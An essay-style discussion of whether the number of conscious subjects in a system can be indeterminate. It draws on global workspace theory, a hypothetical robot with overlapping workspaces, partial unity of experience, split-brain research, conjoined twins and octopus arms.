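
The delivery robot can serve as an example. Its balance, leg and floor-sensing modules are A1, A2 and A3, and its hearing, speech, route-planning and memory modules are B1 to B4. At one moment a shouted warning reaches all seven, a slippery step reaches only the A cluster, and a customer's name reaches only the B cluster. A low-battery signal reaches only balance (A1) and route planning (B3). If each of these audiences has its own store, the number of workspaces depends on the rule for counting them:

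| What counts as a workspace | Workspaces | Conscious contents |
|---|---|---|
| A store that reaches all seven modules | 1 | Warning |
| A store that reaches more than half of them | 2 | Warning, name |
| Any store, whatever its audience | 4 | All four |
| Any store, but stores with a module in common count as one | 1 | All four |

The strictest rule and the most inclusive one both give one workspace, but they disagree about whether three of the four contents are conscious.

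Even if all four contents are conscious, the number of subjects is still open. Suppose two contents are unified when enough modules receive both. If one shared module is enough, there are two overlapping bundles: the warning, the battery signal and the step; and the warning, the battery signal and the name. The step and the name are in different bundles because they have no module in common. If it takes four shared modules, only the warning and the name are unified, and there are three separate bundles. If it takes five, there are four. Nothing in workspace theory determines how many shared modules are required.

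Schwitzgebel and Nelson ask whether there must be a sharp line between one subject whose modules miss some of the information and two subjects who share some of it. They think the same question arises for most theories of consciousness. According to higher-order theories, for example, a mental state is conscious when another state represents it in the right way. A machine could have two systems that represent its states, with partial overlap in the states they represent and the behaviour they influence. Integrated information theory is an exception, since its exclusion principle always produces a whole number of subjects.

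### Joining two brains one connection at a time

A thought experiment that Schwitzgebel and Nelson take from Roelofs's *Combining Minds* makes the case without relying on any particular theory. Two separate brains, each conscious, are slowly joined by adding one neural connection at a time, until they form a single unified subject. There are four possible accounts of what happens to the number of subjects:

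1. It stays the same throughout and is never zero.
2. It is zero throughout.
3. It changes suddenly when a particular connection goes in.
4. It changes gradually, with no sharp boundary.

Roelofs accepts that the number of subjects stays the same when two brains are joined. On Roelofs's view, a radical form of panpsychism, every collection of concrete things is a conscious subject, so the two brains together were already a subject before anyone joined them. Roelofs still thinks there is no exact moment at which two "intelligent subjects" become one. Radical eliminativists, who deny that there are any conscious subjects, hold that the number is always zero. Supporters of integrated information theory have to accept that the number changes suddenly, as does anyone who counts one subject for the whole system, or one for each workspace, and insists that the count is always definite. Schwitzgebel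 and Nelson accept that the number changes gradually.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue against a sudden change because each connection makes only a tiny difference to how the brains work, while the difference between one subject and two seems enormous. Even abrupt changes in nature, such as water freezing or a beam snapping, have intermediate stages when examined closely. Schwitzgebel and Nelson also need only one case with intermediate stages, while a defender of sudden change has to rule them out for every possible way of joining any two subjects.

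Someone who thinks the number of subjects is always definite could reply that one connection sometimes does make a definite difference. In Wallace's model, a single link can join two giant components into one. But in the machine with two clusters of 500 modules, whether a link counted depended on where the threshold was. The defender of a definite number would need a reason to think that there is a natural threshold for unity and that it is exact.

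The boundaries could still be sharp, because a basic law connecting brain activity with experience might have a sharp cutoff, however odd that might look to us. Schwitzgebel and Nelson do not assume materialism, and they mean their argument to hold even if there are such laws. They say they know of no published argument for sharp boundaries that fits a naturalistic view of consciousness, which favors the gradual answer but does not prove it.

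The same reasoning applies between zero and one subject. An embryo without a brain develops into a newborn with one, and it would be surprising if a subject appeared at an exact nanosecond along the way. Schwitzgebel and Nelson imagine discovering that a workspace of size 1,000 supports no subject, a workspace of size 2,000 supports exactly one subject, and sizes in between support something intermediate. A fraction could represent the number of subjects, but its value would depend on the scale. A workspace of size 1,500 supports 0.5 of a subject if the number grows linearly with size, and about 0.58 if it grows with the logarithm of size. Schwitzgebel and Nelson concede that it is not obvious what could make a system 0.8 of a subject rather than some other fraction. It might be more honest to give the number as the range from zero to one, or as the set of both numbers.

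### An orbiting computer with 200 robots

A single count of subjects is even less informative for larger systems. In *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023) described an artificial intelligence made up of a large computer in orbit and 200 robot bodies on a planet, each with its own processors. If the parts are massively interconnected in the right way, the system is plausibly one subject with many bodies. If they exchange only occasional messages, there are plausibly 201 subjects, or 200 if the orbiting computer is not conscious by itself.

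Between these extremes, the connections could have almost any strength. Schwitzgebel and Nelson warn that describing a system halfway between 1 and 201 subjects as having 101 makes it sound too much like 101 ordinary people. If the computer were fully integrated with 100 of the robots and almost cut off from the other 100, there really would be 101 subjects, one large and 100 small. A system in which all 200 robots were half-integrated would be quite different, although averaging would give it the same number.

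A better description might list how closely each robot is connected to the computer. This would take 200 numbers, or more if the robots also exchanged information with one another. Schwitzgebel and Nelson compare such a system to a sky full of clouds. We can sometimes count the clouds, but a map of where they thin out and clump together is sometimes more accurate than any count. There may therefore still be much to say about a system with an indefinite number of subjects.

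### Vague unity, degrees of unity and partial unity

These examples combine three claims about the relation between experiences. Each could be true without the others.

*Unity may be vague.* There may be no fact about whether the robot's experience of the warning is unified with its experience of the step, just as there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

*Unity may come in degrees.* The warning and the step may be unified to a definite degree, such as 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, just as water can have a definite temperature between freezing and boiling.

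*Unity may be partial.* The warning may be fully unified with the step and with the customer's name, while the step and the name are not unified with each other at all. Each pair is then definitely unified or definitely not, but unity is not transitive, meaning that the third pair need not be unified when the other two are.

An objection to one of these claims may not apply to the others. Some philosophers hold that nothing at the basic level of reality is vague, and some hold that phenomenal unity is a basic relation. If both are right, unity cannot be vague. Schwitzgebel and Nelson point out that it could still come in degrees, because a basic quantity can have intermediate values without being vague. Unity could also be partial, since partial unity does not require borderline cases.

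Weak unity is also different from faint experience. Schwitzgebel and Nelson illustrate this with Marcel, the man with the tea and cake. If we try to imagine the taste of the cake being only half-unified with the warmth of the tea, we tend to imagine strong warmth and a faint taste. But the faint taste is still fully unified with the warmth.

### Tiny Overlap and Massive Overlap

Schwitzgebel and Nelson explain partial unity with two imaginary cases. In *Tiny Overlap*, two aliens' brains share a small piece of tissue. Each alien has a million experiences of its own, and they share one, the faint sound of a distant motor. It is natural to say that there are two subjects with one experience in common.

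In *Massive Overlap*, the aliens share a million experiences and differ in only two. These are experiences of a green dot at the far left of the visual field and a red dot at the far right, and each is unified with everything except the other. Here it is natural to say that there is one very slightly disunified subject. If the brains in the first case slowly fuse until they reach the second, at some stage neither description will be clearly right.

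Defining a subject as a maximal bundle gives the expected answer for Tiny Overlap but not for Massive Overlap, because each case contains exactly two maximal bundles. In *Issues of Unity and Objectivity*, Michael Lockwood (1994) discusses a looser definition based on Susan Hurley's notion of *weak unity*, in which each of a subject's experiences is unified with some other, though not necessarily with every other. He objects that this definition is either far too weak or circular. If A is unified with B, and C with D, all four experiences could count as one subject's even when nothing joins the two pairs. Requiring a chain of unified experiences between any two would rule this out, but it would also count the two aliens in Tiny Overlap as one subject, because the sound of the motor connects their experiences in such a chain.

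We could keep counting each maximal bundle as a subject and accept that Massive Overlap contains two. Schwitzgebel and Nelson allow that overlapping bundles may be countable, just as the numbers from 1 to 999,999 and from 2 to 1,000,000 are two sets despite their overlap. They still think it would be wrong to count each bundle as a subject, because the system works, and appears to itself, almost exactly like a single subject.

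Counting bundles can also produce far too many subjects. In *Conscious Subjects Needn't Be Determinately Countable*, Schwitzgebel (2024) uses Daniel Dennett's idea that a content is conscious when it is "famous" in the brain, meaning that it influences many other processes. He imagines two million processes numbered in order. If they form two separate blocks of a million, and processes can influence only others in their own block, there are two subjects. If each process can instead influence any process within a million places of its own number, there are only about one and a half times as many possible connections, but almost every process can influence a slightly different set of others. If each set marks a separate subject, there are about two million subjects, many with nearly identical experiences.

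Philosophers disagree about how to respond to such a surplus. *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism* treats the presence of many near-copies of a person's consciousness as absurd, and takes the difficulty of avoiding it as evidence against physicalism. Segal (2025) describes Roelofs's alternative, which is to count experiencers by "almost identity", so that a crowd of near-copies has roughly the moral weight of one. Segal agrees that this would explain why Massive Overlap seems to contain one subject, but objects that almost identity is itself a matter of degree and would not give a definite number in the middle of the aliens' fusion.

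Opponents can also deny that the aliens share any experience. Each may have its own, exactly similar experience of the motor, in which case there are two separate subjects and no partial unity. The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter supports this reading where there is independent evidence of two subjects, because she thinks an experience is partly identified by whose it is. *The Unity of Consciousness* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001, revised 2025) replies that two subjects might depend partly on the same tissue, and that activity there might be enough for one experience belonging to both. Schechter's rule also fits poorly with defining subjects as bundles of experiences, since we have to identify the experiences before we can say which bundles they form.

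### Whether partial unity is conceivable

Many philosophers reject partial unity because they cannot make sense of it. One version of this objection, which the philosopher Barry Dainton discusses in *Stream of Consciousness* (2000), is that we cannot imagine what partial unity would be like. We can imagine experiencing the warmth of tea together with the taste of cake, and the taste of cake together with a childhood memory. But when we try to imagine both pairs at once, without the warmth and the memory being experienced together, we imagine either all three together or two separate experiences of the taste.

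Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that the demand is contradictory, because meeting it would require bringing three experiences together in one act of imagination while keeping two of them apart. That would be impossible even if partial unity were common. They compare it to asking what it is like to have Marcel's experience of the warmth of his tea together with another person's experience of a piano sonata. There is nothing it is like to have the two together, yet both people exist. A creature whose experiences were only partly unified might be able to imagine such states, because its imagination would be divided in the same way. They note that Dainton gives a similar reply.

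This answers the objection about imagination, and even some opponents of partial unity agree that imagination is a poor guide here. Bayne (2008), in *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome*, says it would be the height of hubris to treat the limits of what we can imagine as the limits of possible experience. He objects instead that partial unity is *inconceivable*. We cannot imagine a bat's experience, but we easily understand the claim that there is something it is like to be a bat. He finds it much harder to understand the claim that there is something it is like to be partially unified. He thinks our acquaintance with our own consciousness arguably shows that two simultaneous experiences unified with a third must be unified with each other.

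The charge of self-contradiction is less effective against this version, because Bayne does not ask anyone to imagine the whole state at once. But his claim may depend on assuming that there must be one thing it is like to be the whole system, which defenders of partial unity deny. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schechter argues that requiring a single point of view would also rule out two separate streams of consciousness in one person, which nobody should reject without looking at the evidence.

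Bayne's account of unity does not settle the matter either. He holds that two experiences are unified when a larger experience includes both. One larger experience could include the warmth and the taste, and another the taste and the memory, but it doesn't follow that any experience includes all three. A similar pattern in reasoning is easy to understand. *Unified vs. Partly Disunified Reasoners* (2024) points out that if one person believes P and another believes Q, nobody will infer "P and Q". In the delivery robot, the A cluster can combine the warning with the step, and the B cluster can combine the warning with the name, but no module can combine the step with the name.

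This leaves Bayne's appeal to our acquaintance with consciousness. People who have only had fully unified experiences could not learn from them whether every possible experience is fully unified. Schwitzgebel also suggests that our own consciousness may be less unified than we suppose, because introspection and memory tend to impose unity on what they examine. If so, introspection would be a poor way to judge how unified our consciousness is. He offers no direct evidence that people are disunified in this way.

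The reply therefore shows that the failure to imagine partial unity is not evidence against it, which weakens Bayne's objection but does not refute it. To show that partial unity is possible, its defenders would also have to explain what makes the taste in both pairs a single experience rather than two that are exactly alike. Bayne argues that nobody could detect such duplicates by introspection, and he takes this as a reason to reject them within one subject. But it is equally unclear how a subject could tell that it was sharing an experience, so any evidence for sharing would have to come from how the system works. Bayne concludes only that the apparent inconceivability of partial unity goes some way towards undermining its appeal, and he leaves open whether consciousness has to be unified in every creature.

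### Whether sharp ignition would give a definite number

Dehaene's version of workspace theory seems to allow a definite, whole number of subjects. If a content ignites either completely or not at all, it is always clear whether it is conscious. Schwitzgebel compares this to basketball, where it is rarely unclear whether the ball has gone through the hoop. He accepts that the human workspace may keep borderline cases rare, although in his 2024 essay he describes the evidence for such sharp ignition as defensible but not decisive.

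Machines may not work this way. Schwitzgebel expects that a different architecture could make "half-ignitions" common, in which a content reaches too many modules to be clearly unconscious but too few to be clearly conscious. Some existing designs, such as the attention mechanism of Bertin-Johannet and colleagues, already select contents by degrees.

Perfectly sharp ignition would remove borderline cases of entry into a workspace, but it would not be enough to make the number of subjects definite, because different contents could still reach different modules. Suppose that each of the delivery robot's four contents ignites completely among the modules it reaches and has no effect anywhere else. It is then clear which modules have the warning, the step, the name or the battery signal, but the step and the name still have no module in common, and the warning still reaches both clusters.

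Schwitzgebel describes a similar robot, which broadcasts information about movement to one area and information about speech to another, with limited connections between them. Its workspaces would partly overlap, as they can in Wallace's model. He illustrates what its experiences might be like with a person on a wet park bench. The sight of the trees might be unified with the feeling of damp, and the damp with a memory of smaller trees, but the sight might not be unified with the memory. He adds that some weaker relation might hold among all three instead.

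Sharp ignition also changes what happens when two brains are gradually joined. Suppose each brain's workspace holds three contents at a time, and every content either crosses completely into the other workspace or stays where it is. The overlap then grows in steps rather than smoothly, with only two stages between sharing no contents and sharing all three. The number of shared contents is definite at every moment, but it is still unclear whether two workspaces that share two of their three contents support one subject or two.

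To get a definite number, the designer would also have to control where contents can go. There is one bundle if every content that ignites reaches the same modules, and there are two if two workspaces share no modules and no content crosses between them. The designer could also make ignition suppress every rival content throughout the machine, as Baars and colleagues think global broadcasts do in the brain. If that left only one content at a time, that content would have nothing to be partially unified with. But a designer who wants a robot to watch its step while listening for its customer's name has a practical reason to let two contents ignite at once and to let urgent warnings reach both workspaces.

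## What divided brains, joined twins and octopuses show

Since the 1940s, surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres that links the brain's hemispheres, to keep epileptic seizures from spreading. This is something like the reverse of joining two brains one connection at a time, which nobody has done. If the operation turns one workspace into two, the split-brain patients Schechter wrote about can help show whether a second workspace brings a second subject.

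### A voice and a hand that disagree

What a person sees to the left of where they are looking goes first to the right hemisphere, which also controls the left hand. What they see to the right goes first to the left hemisphere, which controls the right hand and, in most people, speech. In the 1960s, Roger Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga used this arrangement to test the two hemispheres separately.

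*Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes patients who could name an object that appeared on the right. When it appeared on the left, they said they had seen nothing, yet they could pick it out from several objects with the left hand. One patient, Joe, drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on the left, and his comments showed that he didn't know why. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) recounts a test in which "hot" appeared on the left and "dog" on the right. The patient said "dog" and drew a fire with the left hand, but never reported a hot dog. Each word was available for one kind of response, but apparently no module had both words.

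Some demonstrations are harder to interpret. When a digit appeared to Joe's left, he guessed it aloud while his left hand pointed up or down to correct him, until he reached the right number. This looks like one agent guiding another, but de Haan and colleagues point out that Joe may have known the digit all along and had trouble saying it, in which case the pointing helped him find the word.

Other results never fitted a complete split. The patients behave normally around other people and report feeling unchanged. Most cannot tell whether a shape on the left matches a shape on the right, but they can judge whether two lines, one on each side, would meet if extended. Every patient tested so far can also report, with either hand or in words, that something appeared and where it was. Those who said they saw "nothing" on the left may have meant that they couldn't identify what appeared there.

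### Answers from the whole visual field

Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017, *Split brain*) tested two patients whose scans confirmed that the corpus callosum was completely cut. In five experiments, the patients located, identified or compared shapes and pictures on a screen, answering with the left hand, with the right hand or aloud (Jarrett, 2017, *Looks like we're going to have to re-write the textbooks*).

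Both patients recognised the location, orientation and identity of pictures well above chance across the whole visual field, whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or the voice. If each hemisphere had been a separate agent, the left hand should have done well only with pictures on the left, and the right hand and voice only with pictures on the right. The patients also did well above chance on trials where they were very confident, which Pinto and colleagues take as a sign that they consciously saw the picture. However, they could not compare a shape on one side with a shape on the other.

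The side of the screen did affect how well the patients performed. De Haan and colleagues report that one patient matched pictures to each other better on the left, and matched pictures to words much better on the right. How the patient answered made no difference to either result. So the two hemispheres seem to have had different abilities, while each could pass its answer to the voice and both hands.

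*Conscious unity, split perception* (2017) presents these findings as a serious challenge to workspace theory, which predicts that cutting the connection between the hemispheres will leave two independent agents. Whether the findings do challenge the theory depends on how the answers passed from one hemisphere to the other. De Haan and colleagues describe three possible routes, and more than one may be in use.

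One route runs below the cortex, where the surgery leaves many connections intact. For example, the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, combines visual information from both hemispheres and sends information back to both. Another route relies on each hemisphere having some control over the upper arm on its own side. It is unclear whether a hemisphere can guide the hand on that side by itself, and even if it can, this route could not explain the spoken answers.

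The third is cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere slightly moves the eyes or face and the other picks up the hint. Patients have had years to learn such signals, and an observer might not notice them. A cue can be simple if there are few possible answers. Two yes-or-no signals are enough to pick one picture out of four, while picking one out of a thousand takes about ten. A large set of unfamiliar pictures should therefore hinder cross-cueing more than it would hinder communication through a rich connection in the brain.

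Workspace theory is compatible with all of these routes, because in each case some information reaches both sides. A single subject that survived with no exchange between the sides would be evidence against the theory, but the experiments do not show this.

### One centimetre of fibres

Santander, Bekir and colleagues have since compared complete and partial cuts in new patients, in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*. The study included four adults with complete cuts, two with partial cuts and 100 healthy adults for comparison, according to Petrova (2025) in *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication*. One of the patients with partial cuts, BT, had lost about 90 per cent of his corpus callosum. His surgeon had meant to cut all of it but stopped when an artery became congested, leaving about a centimetre at the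 back, in the splenium.

Bekir and colleagues gave simple bedside tests to BT and three of the patients with complete cuts. All four have their speech areas in the left hemisphere.

| | BT (about 1 cm left) | NR (complete cut) | TJ (complete cut) | LJ (complete cut) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months since surgery | 70 to 87 | 6 | 34 | 26 |
| Saying how many fingers are held up on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | not tested |
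| Naming an object in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |
| Finding a touched spot on the same hand | 10 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 26 of 26 | 3 of 4 |
| Finding the matching spot on the other hand | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |

TJ's results on the touch task are the most convincing, because she made no mistakes when it involved only one hand and did no better than guessing when it involved both. When she held an object in her left hand, she insisted she felt nothing, although she could accurately locate touches on that hand. With her left hand, she followed only 4 of 12 spoken instructions to make a gesture but copied all 9 gestures the experimenter showed her.

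Many of the other scores are each based on only a few trials, and Bekir and colleagues count a patient as disconnected if the patient does not do significantly better than chance on tasks that require communication between the hemispheres. NR named three of five objects in his left hand, three times as many as they would expect from guessing, and this counts as a failure only because it narrowly missed statistical significance.

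Bekir and colleagues conclude that their patients with complete cuts show none of the unified control that Pinto found, and suggest that cross-cueing may explain his results. But Pinto's patients had lived with divided brains for many years, while Bekir's had done so for less than three. As Jarrett notes, the split could be real but temporary. Neither research team is entirely neutral. Lamme, who locates experience outside the workspace, worked with Pinto, and Gazzaniga co-authored both 2025 studies.

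In BT, a small link between the hemispheres seems to have been enough to keep one workspace. He passed all the touch and language tests, although Bekir and colleagues had expected him to fail them because the splenium usually carries visual information. Santander and colleagues scanned the patients at rest and found that activity in the two hemispheres was coordinated in both partial patients, much as in healthy people, but largely separate in those with complete cuts. BT's behaviour is better evidence of a shared workspace than his scan, because coordinated activity does not by itself show that contents are being broadcast.

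The researchers think BT's brain may have rerouted signals through the remaining fibres. Bekir and colleagues suggest that this cannot happen if the remnant is below a threshold size. Another patient, JKN, may have had a smaller remnant, which might explain why JKN lost some abilities. The idea of a threshold resembles Wallace's model, where two large clusters become one after enough links join them. But a tenth of the corpus callosum may still contain more than 20 million fibres, so BT's case doesn't show that a handful of links would be enough.

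BT had also had much longer to recover than the others. But Michael Miller, one of the researchers, suspects that most of the reorganisation happens in the first year (Fernandez, 2025, *New findings in split-brain science*). If so, TJ and LJ had enough time, and the surviving fibres more likely explain the difference. Miller's group has begun to follow patients over time, which should help settle this.

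### Two workspaces, one, or one that moves

On one reading of the split-brain results, each hemisphere has its own workspace and passes the other a little information through cues or deeper pathways. This fits the missing hot dog, TJ's numb-seeming hand and the failure to compare shapes. Pinto's two patients would then be exceptions whose hemispheres must have become unusually good at exchanging answers.

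Pinto and his colleagues favour the view that a single agent sees the whole visual field and controls the whole body, but that information from the two sides stays separate, like the sound and picture of a film that are out of step. This explains why the patients can respond with either hand to what appears on either side. However, the patients can't compare shapes shown on opposite sides, which they should be able to do if one workspace contained both shapes and made them available to the modules it serves.

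*Visual integration across fixation*, a later study of DDC, one of Pinto's patients, suggests a way around this problem. DDC was very poor at matching two stimuli across the midline, though he felt confident of his answers. When the task forced him to work deliberately, one step at a time, he could combine information from the two sides. The study proposes that surgery removed a fast, automatic route between the hemispheres but left a slow, conscious one. If so, DDC might have one workspace that can receive a result from either side but not detailed information from both at once. But working slowly would also give his hemispheres more time to exchange cues, so the result does not rule out two workspaces.

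Bayne has proposed that a single stream of consciousness switches between the hemispheres as attention moves. The stream is in the left hemisphere when the patient says "dog" and in the right when the left hand draws a fire. This explains why observers seldom seem to meet two agents at once. It is less clear how a switching stream could compare a shape on one side with its memory of a shape on the other, unless the memory also crossed. The switching view and the two-workspace view make different predictions only when both hemispheres have demanding, unrelated tasks at the same time.

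Two workspaces with limited exchange seems the best description of TJ. The best description of DDC is much less clear. There may be no single answer for all patients, because surgeons cut more connections in some than in others and the right hemisphere's language ability varies.

Even two workspaces would not settle the number of subjects. *Consciousness after split-brain surgery* (2021) distinguishes unity of agency from unity of experience, and questions whether Pinto's data establish even the first. Inferring separate subjects from separate workspaces also assumes that unity requires joint access, which Bayne rejects. In the joint review *Split-Brain*, Pinto, Bayne, Schechter, Lukas Volz (one of Pinto's main critics) and others agree that the evidence cannot yet show whether these patients have one first-person perspective or two, and they allow that the answer may be something in between.

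### The Hogan twins

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian sisters born in 2006, are joined at the head. A bridge of tissue connects their thalami, the parts of the brain that relay most sensory signals to the cortex. The twins' two brains grew with this link, whereas split-brain patients have a single brain that surgeons later divided.

Most of the striking claims about the twins come from their family and journalists, who say each twin can taste what the other is eating, feel when someone touches her sister, and sometimes say what her sister is looking at. The documented evidence is much more limited. Scans show the bridge between their brains, and press reports describe a test in which doctors covered one twin's eyes, flashed a light at the other, and recorded an electrical response over the first twin's visual cortex. If these reports are accurate, a signal crosses between the brains, but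 this does not show that the first twin saw a flash or could have said anything about it.

In informal demonstrations, one sister could pick up a hint from the other without either noticing, because they can feel each other move and hear each other speak. Some split-brain tests have the same weakness. In a stricter test, researchers would show one twin pictures chosen at random from a large set, block sound and movement as far as possible, and ask the other twin what the pictures showed.

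Even if the family's reports are right, the twins have different tastes and temperaments, and everyone who knows them treats them as two people. The bridge between their brains would then carry experiences, or the information for them, without making the twins one subject. Perhaps it works like a camera that feeds two robots. Each twin's workspace would get some of the same input, but would select and broadcast it separately. Like the two imaginary aliens, the twins might share a single experience or have two similar ones.

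BT's remaining fibres connect areas of cortex, while the twins' bridge connects their thalami. What a link connects may therefore matter as much as how large it is. This conclusion is only tentative, because the two cases differ in many other ways, including how the brains developed.

### Eight arms and a central brain

An octopus has about 500 million neurons, roughly two thirds of them in its arms. Each arm has its own nerve cord, which can organise movements such as reaching and grasping and has only sparse connections to the central brain. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks we should at least consider that an octopus has several selves. One proposal is that it has nine, one for the central brain and one for each arm.

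The best evidence that octopus arms can act independently comes from amputated arms. Gottlieb, who examined the question for Rethink Priorities, describes experiments from 1963 in which severed arms still pulled away from a pinprick and grasped when something touched their suckers. The philosopher Sidney Carls-Diamante argues that each arm is a cognitive system in its own right, although she defines cognition loosely enough to include basic coordination of sensing and movement.

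An attached octopus arm is less independent than a severed one. Researchers have trained octopuses to guide one arm through a maze to a target that the animal could see but the arm could not sense. The arm has no eyes, so the central brain must have had some control over where it went. Pain seems to depend on the central brain too. In a 2021 study, the biologist Robyn Crook injected acid into octopuses. They groomed the injection site until she numbed it with lidocaine, and they came to prefer the chamber where they had received the lidocaine. Crook holds that the central brain, rather than the arm, processes such signals. Gottlieb concludes that an octopus may feel pain *in* an arm without the arm feeling anything.

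He finds some evidence that each arm has a mind, but none that this mind is conscious or that it can feel anything good or bad. People with complete spinal injuries feel nothing in their legs, yet their legs still pull away from harmful stimuli, so withdrawal alone is poor evidence of pain. There is some reason to think that an octopus has something like a global workspace, but no evidence that any of its arms has one. A chain of reflexes could produce the amputated arm's behaviour without a workspace.

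Gottlieb gives a probability of 0.025 to the claim that octopuses normally contain up to nine subjects whose welfare matters. The expected number is 1.2 if we assume nine subjects in that case and one otherwise. He gives a probability of 0.035 to the claim that several subjects exist in rare conditions, such as when all the arms are severed or the brain is not controlling them. For split-brain patients, his probability is up to 0.1. These low probabilities depend heavily on his assumption that an animal has one subject unless there is strong evidence of more. Someone without that assumption might give higher probabilities, but would still need a reason to think the arms are conscious.

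### A demanding task for each stream

Hypnosis and dissociative identity disorder may also involve parallel streams of consciousness. In dissociative identity disorder, a person seems to have two or more personalities. Some hypnotised people seem to have a "hidden observer" that can report things the person denies noticing. Riddle and Schooler suggest looking for interference between the suspected streams in both cases. One personality might hold a list of digits in mind while another counts backwards, or the hidden observer might do one task while the hypnotised person does another.

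Normally the two tasks would interfere with each other. Suppose a woman counts backwards at 30 steps a minute, but at only 20 when she also has to remember six digits. If another of her personalities could remember the digits as well as usual while she still managed 30 steps, the tasks would not be drawing on the same limited capacity. Riddle and Schooler predict this but report no results from such an experiment.

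They say only that a positive result would add weight to the idea of parallel streams. That caution is appropriate, because unconscious processing could also explain such a result. Well-practised tasks can escape the two-task bottleneck in ordinary people, and the digits might be stored unconsciously until someone asked for them. Gottlieb makes the general point that unconscious processes can do much more than people tend to assume. The experimenters would therefore need two tasks that still interfere with each other in other people after the same amount of practice, and a way to check that neither task can be done unconsciously. That check is hard to design because a second personality's report of having been conscious is itself in doubt.

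Interference would not rule out two streams either. Two subjects in one brain would share its blood supply, its level of arousal and many deeper structures, so each could slow the other. The test measures whether two processes share a resource, and subjects might share resources without sharing experiences.

### What an engineer could do that a surgeon cannot

In the University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017), Pinto says that studying split-brain patients is the only way to find out what happens when large parts of a brain stop communicating. There are fewer of these patients every year, and nobody can isolate such large parts in a healthy brain. An engineer could cut the link between the delivery robot's two workspaces, test the robot, restore the link and test it again, then repeat the experiment on identical copies.

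The robot's workspaces share a body, so one might learn to signal to the other by slightly changing how the robot walks, much as a patient's hemisphere might use an eye movement. The engineer would have to look for such routes as well as cut the cable, and it would help to switch off learning for the first test. If the robot failed at first and recovered after learning was switched back on, the engineer could trace the route it had learned. Researchers have so far been able to do this only roughly in BT's brain.

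The choice of task matters too. Pinto's patients could answer questions about either side of the screen but could not compare the two. The delivery robot might likewise respond correctly to both the slippery step and the shouted warning even if its workspaces had not merged. To test for merging, the engineer should include tasks that require information from each workspace, and then gradually raise the capacity of the link between them. Performance might improve smoothly, or it might jump at some point, as Bekir and colleagues suspect it does in the brain. We would learn far more about how workspaces merge from either result than we can from a handful of patients with different injuries.

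Consciousness survives the loss of a hemisphere, but we have no comparable reason to expect experience in half a robot. Even if both workspaces had conscious contents, knowing the exact capacity of the link between them would not show whether those contents were experienced together, and so how many subjects the robot had. Asking the robot would not help either, since only the workspace with the speech module could answer.
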